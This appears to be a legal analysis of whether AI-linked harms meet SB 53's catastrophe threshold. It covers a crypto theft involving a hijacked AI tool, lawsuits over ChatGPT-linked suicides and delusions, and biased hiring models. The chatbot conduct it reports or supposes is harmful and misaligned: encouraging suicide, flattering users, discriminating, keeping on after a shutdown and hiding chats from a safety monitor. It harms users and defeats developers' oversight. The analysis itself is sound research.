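On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (Condon, 2026) reported that the theft took minutes and that the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI had linked the same group to the 2025 theft of $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange.

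The loss was more than six times the threshold, and it clearly came from one incident, because the hackers hit one exchange in one short attack. They then spent days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). This laundering hid the stolen property but didn't add to the loss, so it doesn't make the incidents harder to count.

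The theft still falls outside the definition, as far as anyone has shown, because people directed it. Radcliffe (2026) reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. In November, Futurism reported that the company's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

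The state's best argument is about the hijacked tool. If the tool ran on a frontier model, that model arguably evaded its user's control when it stopped serving Binance. It may also have materially contributed to the theft. But a model that follows a thief's instructions hasn't evaded control in the ordinary sense, because the hackers took control of it from Binance.

Binance promised to repay its customers in full and said it held enough of the stolen currencies to cover 90% of the missing assets. If it keeps that promise, the loss will fall mainly on one company instead of being spread across many customers. The definition doesn't depend on who bears the loss in the end, so repayment wouldn't bring a theft like this below the threshold.

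## Could suicides and mental illness linked to chatbots meet the threshold?

SB 53's list of conduct includes theft but not encouraging someone to commit suicide, so suicides linked to chatbots probably can't meet the threshold, however many there are. By December 2026, OpenAI nonetheless faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco over suicides and other harm to users, plus suits from nine states.

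### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week, but didn't give the total number of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put that total at 800 million earlier the same month. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in a set of difficult test conversations, before and after an update.

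| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number if there are 800 million users | Good responses in difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

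The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

These figures count people in distress, most of whom may have been just as distressed before they opened the app. OpenAI looked for symptoms in what people wrote, whatever they had come to talk about. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly described the 560,000 as users turning to the chatbot for mental health help.

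The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is roughly what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so it is not in itself a sign of harm. If ChatGPT's users seriously consider suicide as often as American adults do (about 5% a year), and each mentions it in only one week of the year, about 0.1% of users would mention it in any given week. This comparison is crude, because planning suicide is rarer than considering it, many people would never tell a chatbot, and others would bring it up every night for months.

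In a September 2025 interview, Altman made a similar estimate for deaths. About 15,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and roughly a tenth of the world's people talk to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those who died had talked to it. That comes to 78,000 a year. ChatGPT would have to contribute to only about one in 1,500 of those deaths to pass 50 in a year, but the estimate doesn't show whether it contributed to any.

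The estimates may also include many false alarms. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. If the system wrongly flagged just 5 users in every 10,000, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 apparent cases of psychosis or mania. Even the clinicians who graded the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

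Multiplying the estimated 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning by the updated model's 9% test failure rate wouldn't give a reliable count of people who get a bad response. The tests were deliberately hard, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says their error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI did estimate that bad responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real conversations, but it didn't publish the rate they had fallen from. That rate would be much more useful for estimating harm than the number of distressed users.

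### What the studies have found

Surveys find that heavy users of chatbots have somewhat worse mental health. In a survey of about 21,000 American adults that Roy Perlis and colleagues published in January 2026, people who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

Experiments have so far found less evidence of harm. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke to it and what they talked about. Those who chose to spend the most time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers didn't randomize the hours, so, as with a survey, we can't tell whether heavy use caused these differences.

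Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. The result is reassuring about light use, but we can infer little from it about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and the lawsuits are mostly about such people.

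Some chatbots can help people with mental illness. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave half of them Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Depressed users' symptoms fell by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. However, staff monitored Therabot's messages, and most people use general chatbots without that supervision.

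For rare and severe harm, clinical records are more informative than averages. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The search could only find what patients mentioned and staff wrote down, so the count could be far too low. It could also be too high, because someone becoming psychotic may talk obsessively to a chatbot without the chatbot making anything worse.

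All these results could be right if chatbots do most people little harm, help some and badly hurt a few, because an average would hide the harm to those few. Suppose a model talks 1,000 people out of suicide in a year and encourages 60 others who then die by suicide. A trial large enough to measure deaths would find that the model saves lives, but the model would still have contributed to 60 deaths. Nothing in SB 53's definition lets a developer subtract the people its model saved.

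### What the families and states allege

The best-known case concerns one user's conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to the chatbot. His parents say it went from his homework assistant to his "suicide coach", as Courthouse News reported, and that it helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

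OpenAI answered that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The two sides could both be right about what the record contains, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give encouragement in between. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would not settle whether the model "materially contributed", because a substantial-factor test does not require it to be the only cause.

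Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of these seven people had died by suicide. The suits claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025).

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers the June order consolidating the California suits. The motion that led to the order lists eight of them. Five of the eight include wrongful death claims, and the people who died were between 16 and 48. Other plaintiffs survived. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, is on behalf of a 34-year-old who says the company's conduct nearly killed him.

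In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1 and that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the strict rules on defective products.

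One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and didn't end the conversation when the boy asked whether he should kill himself.

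The state governments' suits are broader. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite suicides, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. Florida's concerns are similar, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. A state can win a case about false safety claims without proving how many people died.

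Even if plaintiffs proved one death or serious injury in each of the 33 coordinated suits, the total would be below the threshold of 50. But lawsuits are a poor way to count victims, because many families never look at the chat history and some who sue will be wrong about the cause. The true number could be anywhere from zero to thousands.

### Is psychosis a serious injury?

Deaths are easy to classify, but many of the plaintiffs are alive. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of them, says Mariah Hill and Garrett Works suffered "AI-induced psychosis" over several months and are recovering. If psychiatric illness counts as "serious injury" under SB 53, a developer could cross the threshold without anyone dying or being physically hurt.

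The act doesn't define "serious injury". One good argument for including mental illness is that the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", while the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control refer to "bodily injury". Legislators who use two phrases in the same act usually mean different things by them. If they had wanted only physical injuries to count toward a catastrophe, they could have written "serious bodily injury", which California's criminal law already defines.

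On the other hand, the phrase comes right after "the death of", and courts often interpret a vague term by the words around it. The conduct on the list, from nerve gas to assault, mostly causes physical injury. The drafters may also have left out "bodily" without thinking about it.

"Serious injury" is probably best read as a term that can include severe psychiatric illness, because someone who spends a month in a hospital with psychosis is seriously injured in the ordinary sense. California's workplace safety law offers some support, since it generally treats an injury or illness as serious if the worker needs to stay in a hospital for treatment. That test would also be a convenient place to draw the line, and it would exclude a bad month or a strong attachment to a chatbot. A suicide attempt that leaves lasting physical damage would count on any reading.

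New York judges might accept psychiatric injury more easily than California judges. In *Lavanant v. General Accident* (1992), New York's highest court held that even "bodily injury" could cover purely emotional harm in an insurance policy that defined the term to include sickness and disease. California's appeals courts have generally refused to read "bodily injury" that way in insurance policies.

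### Encouraging suicide is a different crime

The state would first have to show that a frontier model was involved. Many of the lawsuits are about GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't said how much computing it used to train that model, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated an amount well below 10^26 operations. If the estimate is right, GPT-4o isn't a frontier model, and harm linked to it couldn't count toward the threshold. OpenAI's newer models are more likely to qualify as frontier models.

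The bigger obstacle is the list of qualifying conduct. Only two items on it could apply to a chatbot that talks someone into suicide. One is evading control, and the other is an act without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a human did it. The lack of oversight is probably easy to show in an ordinary chat, because no employee is watching and a user being persuaded to die isn't meaningfully supervising the model.

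But California treats encouraging suicide as its own crime. Under section 401 of the Penal Code, anyone who deliberately "aids, advises, or encourages" another person to commit suicide is guilty of a felony. In *In re Joseph G.* (1983), the California Supreme Court reviewed the case of a teenager who survived a suicide pact in which his friend died. A lower court had found that he committed murder. The Supreme Court held that he was guilty at most of aiding a suicide, and distinguished people who help someone toward suicide from people who carry out the killing themselves. A chatbot that only produces words belongs in the first group.

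Assault fits even worse, because California defines it as an attempt to commit a violent injury on someone, with the present ability to do it, and words alone don't meet that definition.

The October suits that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed for the families allege manslaughter and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, among other things. SB 53 lists neither crime. Manslaughter was also the charge in the most famous American prosecution over messages that encouraged a suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his plan to kill himself.

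A lawyer for the state could still argue for murder. In California, killing someone in conscious disregard of human life can be murder even without intent to kill. If a user has told a model about a suicide plan twenty times, a human in the model's place would know the danger. The argument is strongest if the model deceives the user. If it convinces a psychotic man that a poison is medicine, and he drinks it expecting to get better, he hasn't committed suicide, and a person who knowingly told him that lie could be guilty of murder.

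Most of the alleged conversations aren't like that. In the Raine and Habib cases, the families say the chatbot helped or persuaded a boy who understood that he would die. A judge would hesitate to call this murder when legislators have made the same conduct a separate crime with a much lighter sentence.

The conduct test therefore probably excludes these deaths, however many there are. SB 1047's broader list of crimes might have included them, because section 401 describes a crime that requires intent.

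### When a deluded user kills someone else

Killings of other people come closer to fitting the list. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate says ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her, Fortune (2025) reported. His own estate has sued separately in federal court over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case while the state case continues, according to Daily Journal (2026).

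Soelberg committed the killing, but in California someone who knowingly advises and encourages a murder can also be guilty of it. If a model did the same, its conduct might be murder "if a human did it", whereas encouraging a suicide in the same way would come under section 401.

Much would then depend on how much the user's chats revealed about their plans. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. SB 53 compares the model to an imaginary human, who wouldn't be an accomplice to a plan they didn't know about.

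If a frontier model knowingly urged one man to shoot into a crowd, and he killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the case might meet every test. If it urged 51 users to kill one relative each, in different towns and months, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe because each killing would be a separate incident.

The suicides are also hard to count as a single incident. Each followed separate conversations, which in several cases went on for months. The best candidate for a common incident is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but it lasted only days, so it can't connect deaths a year apart.

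### Could it be a loss of control?

A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is reportable even if there is only one victim. If a conversation that ended in suicide counted as a loss of control, OpenAI might have to send California a report on each such death it discovered.

This argument has some merit, because the act doesn't define "loss of control". Developers train their models to discourage suicide, so a model that encourages a user to die is doing something its developer tried to prevent. OpenAI acknowledges that in rare cases a model "may not behave as intended" in these conversations.

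A model that invents a legal citation also gives a response its developer didn't want. If every unwanted response were a loss of control, any that led to even a minor injury, such as a broken wrist, would be a critical safety incident. Legislators listed loss of control alongside stolen weights and models that deceive their developers, which suggests they meant a model that its developer can't direct or stop. OpenAI could change or withdraw ChatGPT throughout the period the families describe, as it did with the April 2025 update.

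Neither side in the Raine case has much reason to describe it as a loss of control. The parents say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because they have to prove a design defect. OpenAI says ChatGPT didn't cause the death.

If a companion agent kept messaging a suicidal user after the developer had tried to shut it down, or hid the conversation from the developer's safety monitor, and the user died, that would be a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and California's rule would require a report. If the user became psychotic but survived without a physical injury, the rule probably wouldn't require one, because this part of the act does specify "bodily" injury.

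### California's yearly figures

Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which deals with this harm directly. It took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those that businesses use only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably qualifies, although OpenAI could argue that it built ChatGPT for other purposes.

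An operator can't offer a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the procedure, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

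As signed by Newsom, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must give the number of crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The law sets no minimum number of victims, no computing threshold and no list of crimes, and nobody has to decide which conversations belong to the same incident.

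The number of referrals is a weak measure of harm, however. If ChatGPT gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate, it would give about 62 million a year worldwide. The figure would rise if more people were suicidal, but also if the company gained users or got better at detecting distress. An operator whose chatbot never detected distress would have no referrals to report. Operators also don't have to report how many of the users they referred later died, or how often the chatbot made things worse.

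## Could systematic discrimination meet the threshold?

SB 53 defines a catastrophe in terms of deaths, serious injuries and lost property, so discrimination is hard to fit into the definition even when it affects millions of people. For example, when a hiring model rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, she is not injured and loses none of the money she already had.

### One model, many employers

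If ten companies rent the same screening model, someone who applies to all ten may get the same verdict ten times, whereas a prejudiced manager can keep that person out of only one company. Researchers call this shared use of one model algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) described the worry that it could lock people out of a whole job market, and added that it can also make hiring decisions worse on average. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that organizations share systems because few can afford to build their own, and lists healthcare, lending and criminal justice as other areas where this happens.

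Some of the best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a single poor performance could affect nearly a year of applications. Some companies also used the same model as others, and 42 models were shared in this way.

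Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would predict. They might still have been recommended for other positions. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models for the researchers, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But in a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

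Adding cases together usually makes diffuse harm easier to see, but here it hid the racial disparities. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look for ratios below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

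If all applicants to the positions with these disparities had been recommended at the rate of the most favored group, Black and Asian applicants would have received about 40,800 more recommendations. That is probably an undercount, because most applicants didn't state their race. Even if lost pay counted toward the threshold, the total would reach $1 billion only if each missing recommendation cost an applicant about $24,500 on average, and a recommendation only got someone considered by a recruiter.

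In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by predicted costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Mistakes like this could kill people, and deaths would not raise the question of property damage, but ranking patients badly isn't murder or any other listed conduct.

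### Why people may never find out

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of his mental health condition.

Most people in Behm's position never learn this much. To recognize discrimination, an applicant has to know how the model treated other people, but she sees only her own result. US federal law requires lenders to tell rejected borrowers the main reasons, but a borrower who is told she has "too much debt" can't tell whether the same model approved other people with the same debts. Employers often give rejected applicants no reason.

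Bias in software should be easier to prove than harm from a drug in one respect, because anyone with access to a hiring model can give it the same application under a different name and compare the results. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular Vioxx patient without the drug.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models using about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. They invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

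The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Among a million Black applicants, that gap would mean about 21,000 fewer interviews. An earlier experiment with fictitious applications found a smaller gap of 1.6 points at 108 large American companies. But of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favored men, while most later models favored women.

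The averages are weak evidence about any one applicant. Changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, and in 443 of those the Black candidate got the interview.

The experiment is good evidence that models can be biased and that the direction of the bias can change from one version to the next. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, because the candidates were invented and employers may give a model much more detailed instructions than the researchers did. The researchers tested smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead of their flagships. The model with the largest racial gap, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is far too small to count as a frontier model.

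### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

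Workday had objected that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Rita Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep the applicants from hearing about the case. If bias had cost applicants one dollar in expected pay for each of those rejected applications, the total would have passed $1 billion.

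Lin grouped the applicants because Mobley had plausibly alleged a "unified policy", Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. The court could decide for all of them at once whether that system disadvantaged older people, even if employers used it differently. This makes it easier for victims of a shared model to sue together than for victims of many prejudiced managers. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, mainly because local managers had decided their pay and promotions. It suggested that the women could have sued together if Walmart had given them all a biased test.

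Lin's reasoning gives limited support to the argument that a million rejections by one model are a single incident. A unified policy can last for years, and it resembles the "course of conduct" that legislators removed from SB 53. Lin grouped the claims to decide whether the system was discriminatory. She did not have to add up anyone's losses, and she left open the option of calculating damages person by person. For the request that the court stop the practice, she treated the injury as the loss of an equal chance to compete, whether or not the applicant would have got the job. That injury is even further from a loss of property than lost wages are.

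By December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two defeats for the company among the year's rulings. In June, Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can sue over software that disadvantages older people.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias tests from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over applicant data that belongs to its customers (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Rerunning the applications would be an excellent test, but the plaintiffs may not get the materials they need.

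More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject the broader class actions the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject. It also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that never turned on the disputed features. That last point is serious because most applications fail for ordinary reasons. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

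### A million applicants and $1.5 billion

Suppose a frontier model screens a million older applicants for jobs that pay $50,000 a year, and its bias lowers each person's chance of being hired by three percentage points. Each applicant loses $1,500 in expected first-year pay, and together they lose $1.5 billion.

In reality, about 30,000 of them miss out on a $50,000 job and the other 970,000 lose no pay. Nobody can tell who the 30,000 are without rerunning the applications. Total wages may not fall, because employers presumably give the same jobs to younger people.

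The case would pass several of the tests in SB 53. The amount is large enough, the model clearly contributed, and a developer that had tested for bias could have foreseen the result. Three tests remain:

- **Property.** The applicants lost pay for work they hadn't done, in jobs they didn't have, so they probably lost no property.
- **Single incident.** A year of separate decisions for many employers is probably many incidents.
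- **Listed conduct.** Rejecting someone because of age is illegal, but it isn't on the act's list.

A refused loan doesn't meet the threshold for the same reasons. The applicant doesn't get the money, but she doesn't take on the debt either. Humiliation is also a harm, but it isn't a loss of property and usually isn't a serious injury.

### Is a lost chance property?

The best argument against this conclusion relies on the act's wording. Property can be intangible, and the act would not need to exclude falls in the value of equity if purely financial losses never counted. So a lawyer for the applicants could argue that legislators meant to include financial losses in general and made an exception only for equity.

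That argument works for money people already have or are owed. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that wages a worker has earned but not received are the worker's property. Government benefits can be property too. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), it explained that people have a property interest in a benefit if they have a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of getting it. The teacher in that case, whose university didn't rehire him after a one-year contract, had no property interest in the next year's job.

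Those last two cases are about the Constitution, which protects property for different reasons than SB 53 does. *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) is more relevant because it applied California law to a lost business opportunity. A company stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought radar equipment from the manufacturer it represented. A competitor won the contract, allegedly with bribes and sexual favors. The California Supreme Court held that the company couldn't recover the commission as lost property, because it had only expected to be paid. The company could still sue for interference with its business prospects, so the law protected the lost chance without treating it as property.

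An applicant with a 3% chance of a job has a much weaker claim than the company in *Korea Supply*. The result would be different if a biased model caused people to lose money. Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States pay over $450 million a year more in mortgage interest than equally risky borrowers. They actually pay this money, so it is arguably a loss of property. At that rate, the total would pass $1 billion in a little over two years. But it is spread across thousands of separate loans from many lenders, and overcharging someone isn't theft unless it involves deception.

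### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took money that people already had. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips from years before.

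The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. That was roughly US$1.3 billion at the exchange rates of the time, which is above California's threshold. But a false demand isn't a loss of property until someone pays it, and the government collected about A$751 million, or US$550 million. It agreed in 2020 to refund the money and has since agreed to pay hundreds of millions more in compensation.

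A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and was confident there were other cases it had not heard about. The government had earlier disclosed that 2,030 people died after receiving a Robodebt letter between July 2016 and October 2018. That figure includes deaths from every cause, so it can't show how many people the scheme killed without a comparison group.

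The commission blamed people much more than the software, which did simple arithmetic. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, but ministers and officials went ahead without changing the law.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Discrimination was a larger part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating. It could demand a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a statistical model to choose which claims officials should check, and for several years the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful.

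The government has recognized around 40,000 parents as victims. They are entitled to at least €30,000 each, or €1.2 billion in total, although this is compensation, not the amount the tax authority took. Families lost homes, jobs and marriages. The press has linked suicides to the scandal, but there is no official count.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Officials used the model to help decide whom to investigate, but the harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, including harm to Dutch citizens.

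Neither scheme used a frontier model, since none existed at the time. Even if one had made the same decisions, neither scheme would have been a single incident, because both ran for years. It would also be hard to call the conduct theft by false pretense, because applying a bad formula isn't knowingly lying. An American agency that copied Robodebt might not be able to rely on the act's exclusion for lawful federal activity.

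### Size, timing or the kind of harm

The table assumes that a frontier model makes every decision without human supervision. In the first four rows, each of a million people loses $1,500.

| Case | More than $1 billion? | Loss of property? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring over a year | Yes, if expected pay counts | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Biased hiring in one night | Yes, if expected pay counts | Probably not | Probably | No |
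| Overcharging minority borrowers for a year | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No, without deception |
| Deliberately underpaying older workers on one payday | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Robodebt | Claimed, but not collected | Yes, for money collected | No | Probably not |

Systematic discrimination falls outside the definition mainly because of the kind of harm it causes and because the list of conduct includes no form of discrimination. The size of the harm is rarely the main problem, since a model that screens hundreds of millions of applications can cause a huge total loss with a very small bias. Timing is a bigger obstacle, but biased hiring would fall outside the definition even if it all happened in one night. European law, by contrast, treats harm to fundamental rights as a separate category.

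The underpaid workers are the exception. California treats deliberately withholding more than $950 in wages from an employee as a form of grand theft, so a payroll agent that did this to a million older workers would probably meet every test, if its developer could have foreseen it. But the wage theft would be the reason, and the result under SB 53 would be the same if the agent had picked the workers at random.

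## How do other laws count harm spread over many people?

SB 53's drafters could have borrowed from several laws that deal with small harms to many people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, adds small injuries together. Product-safety regulators consider how many defective products are in use and how dangerous each one is. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and the European Union's AI Act lists certain collective harms.

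### Adding up small injuries

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair business practices. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC explained when it considers an injury to consumers unfair. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. A footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Congress wrote the three tests into the act in 1994, and courts still quote the footnote.

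*Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988) shows how small the individual losses can be. Orkin, a pest control company, had promised customers a fixed yearly fee, then raised it on about 207,000 contracts. It collected more than $7 million extra over four years, or about $34 per customer. A federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that this harm was substantial. The court didn't have to decide whether 207,000 overcharges were one incident, because Section 5 applies to practices.

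The Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010) is closer to AI fraud. Neovi ran Qchex, a website that let people create and send checks without proving that the bank account was theirs. Over six years, the company froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The exact number of fraudulent checks was unknown, but the court held that these figures were enough to show substantial injury.

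Qchex argued that its users had committed the frauds, and that thieves who already had someone's bank details would have caused trouble anyway. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. A company can be responsible for harm others inflict if that harm is a predictable consequence of what it does, and it is no defense that someone else would have harmed the same victims.

Under SB 53, frauds committed by a thousand unconnected gangs using the same model are at least a thousand incidents. The FTC could instead treat the developer's sale of a poorly protected tool as one practice and count all the losses together. It would still need evidence that the developer could predict the fraud. This was easy to show in the Qchex case, because the company's president testified that it had expected fraud from the start.

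Harm is also easier to prove than in an ordinary injury case. According to the court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ideal*, the agency must prove that the practice affected an overwhelming number of consumers and did actual harm, but not that it injured every consumer.

The unfairness test suits the other kinds of diffuse harm less well. It depends on net effects, so a chatbot that talks 1,000 people out of suicide and encourages 60 others to attempt it might not be unfair. Emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count, though risks to health and safety do. The test also requires harm to consumers, and a job applicant isn't obviously a consumer.

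Congress has also made it politically risky for the FTC to use this power broadly. In 1980, it briefly let the agency's funding lapse after the agency proposed restricting television advertising to children. FTC official Howard Beales said in a 2003 speech that the agency had misused the power in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it thought violated public policy. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (Herrine 2021) disputes the usual account that the broad approach failed on its merits, but agrees that the FTC now uses the power rarely and mostly in egregious cases.

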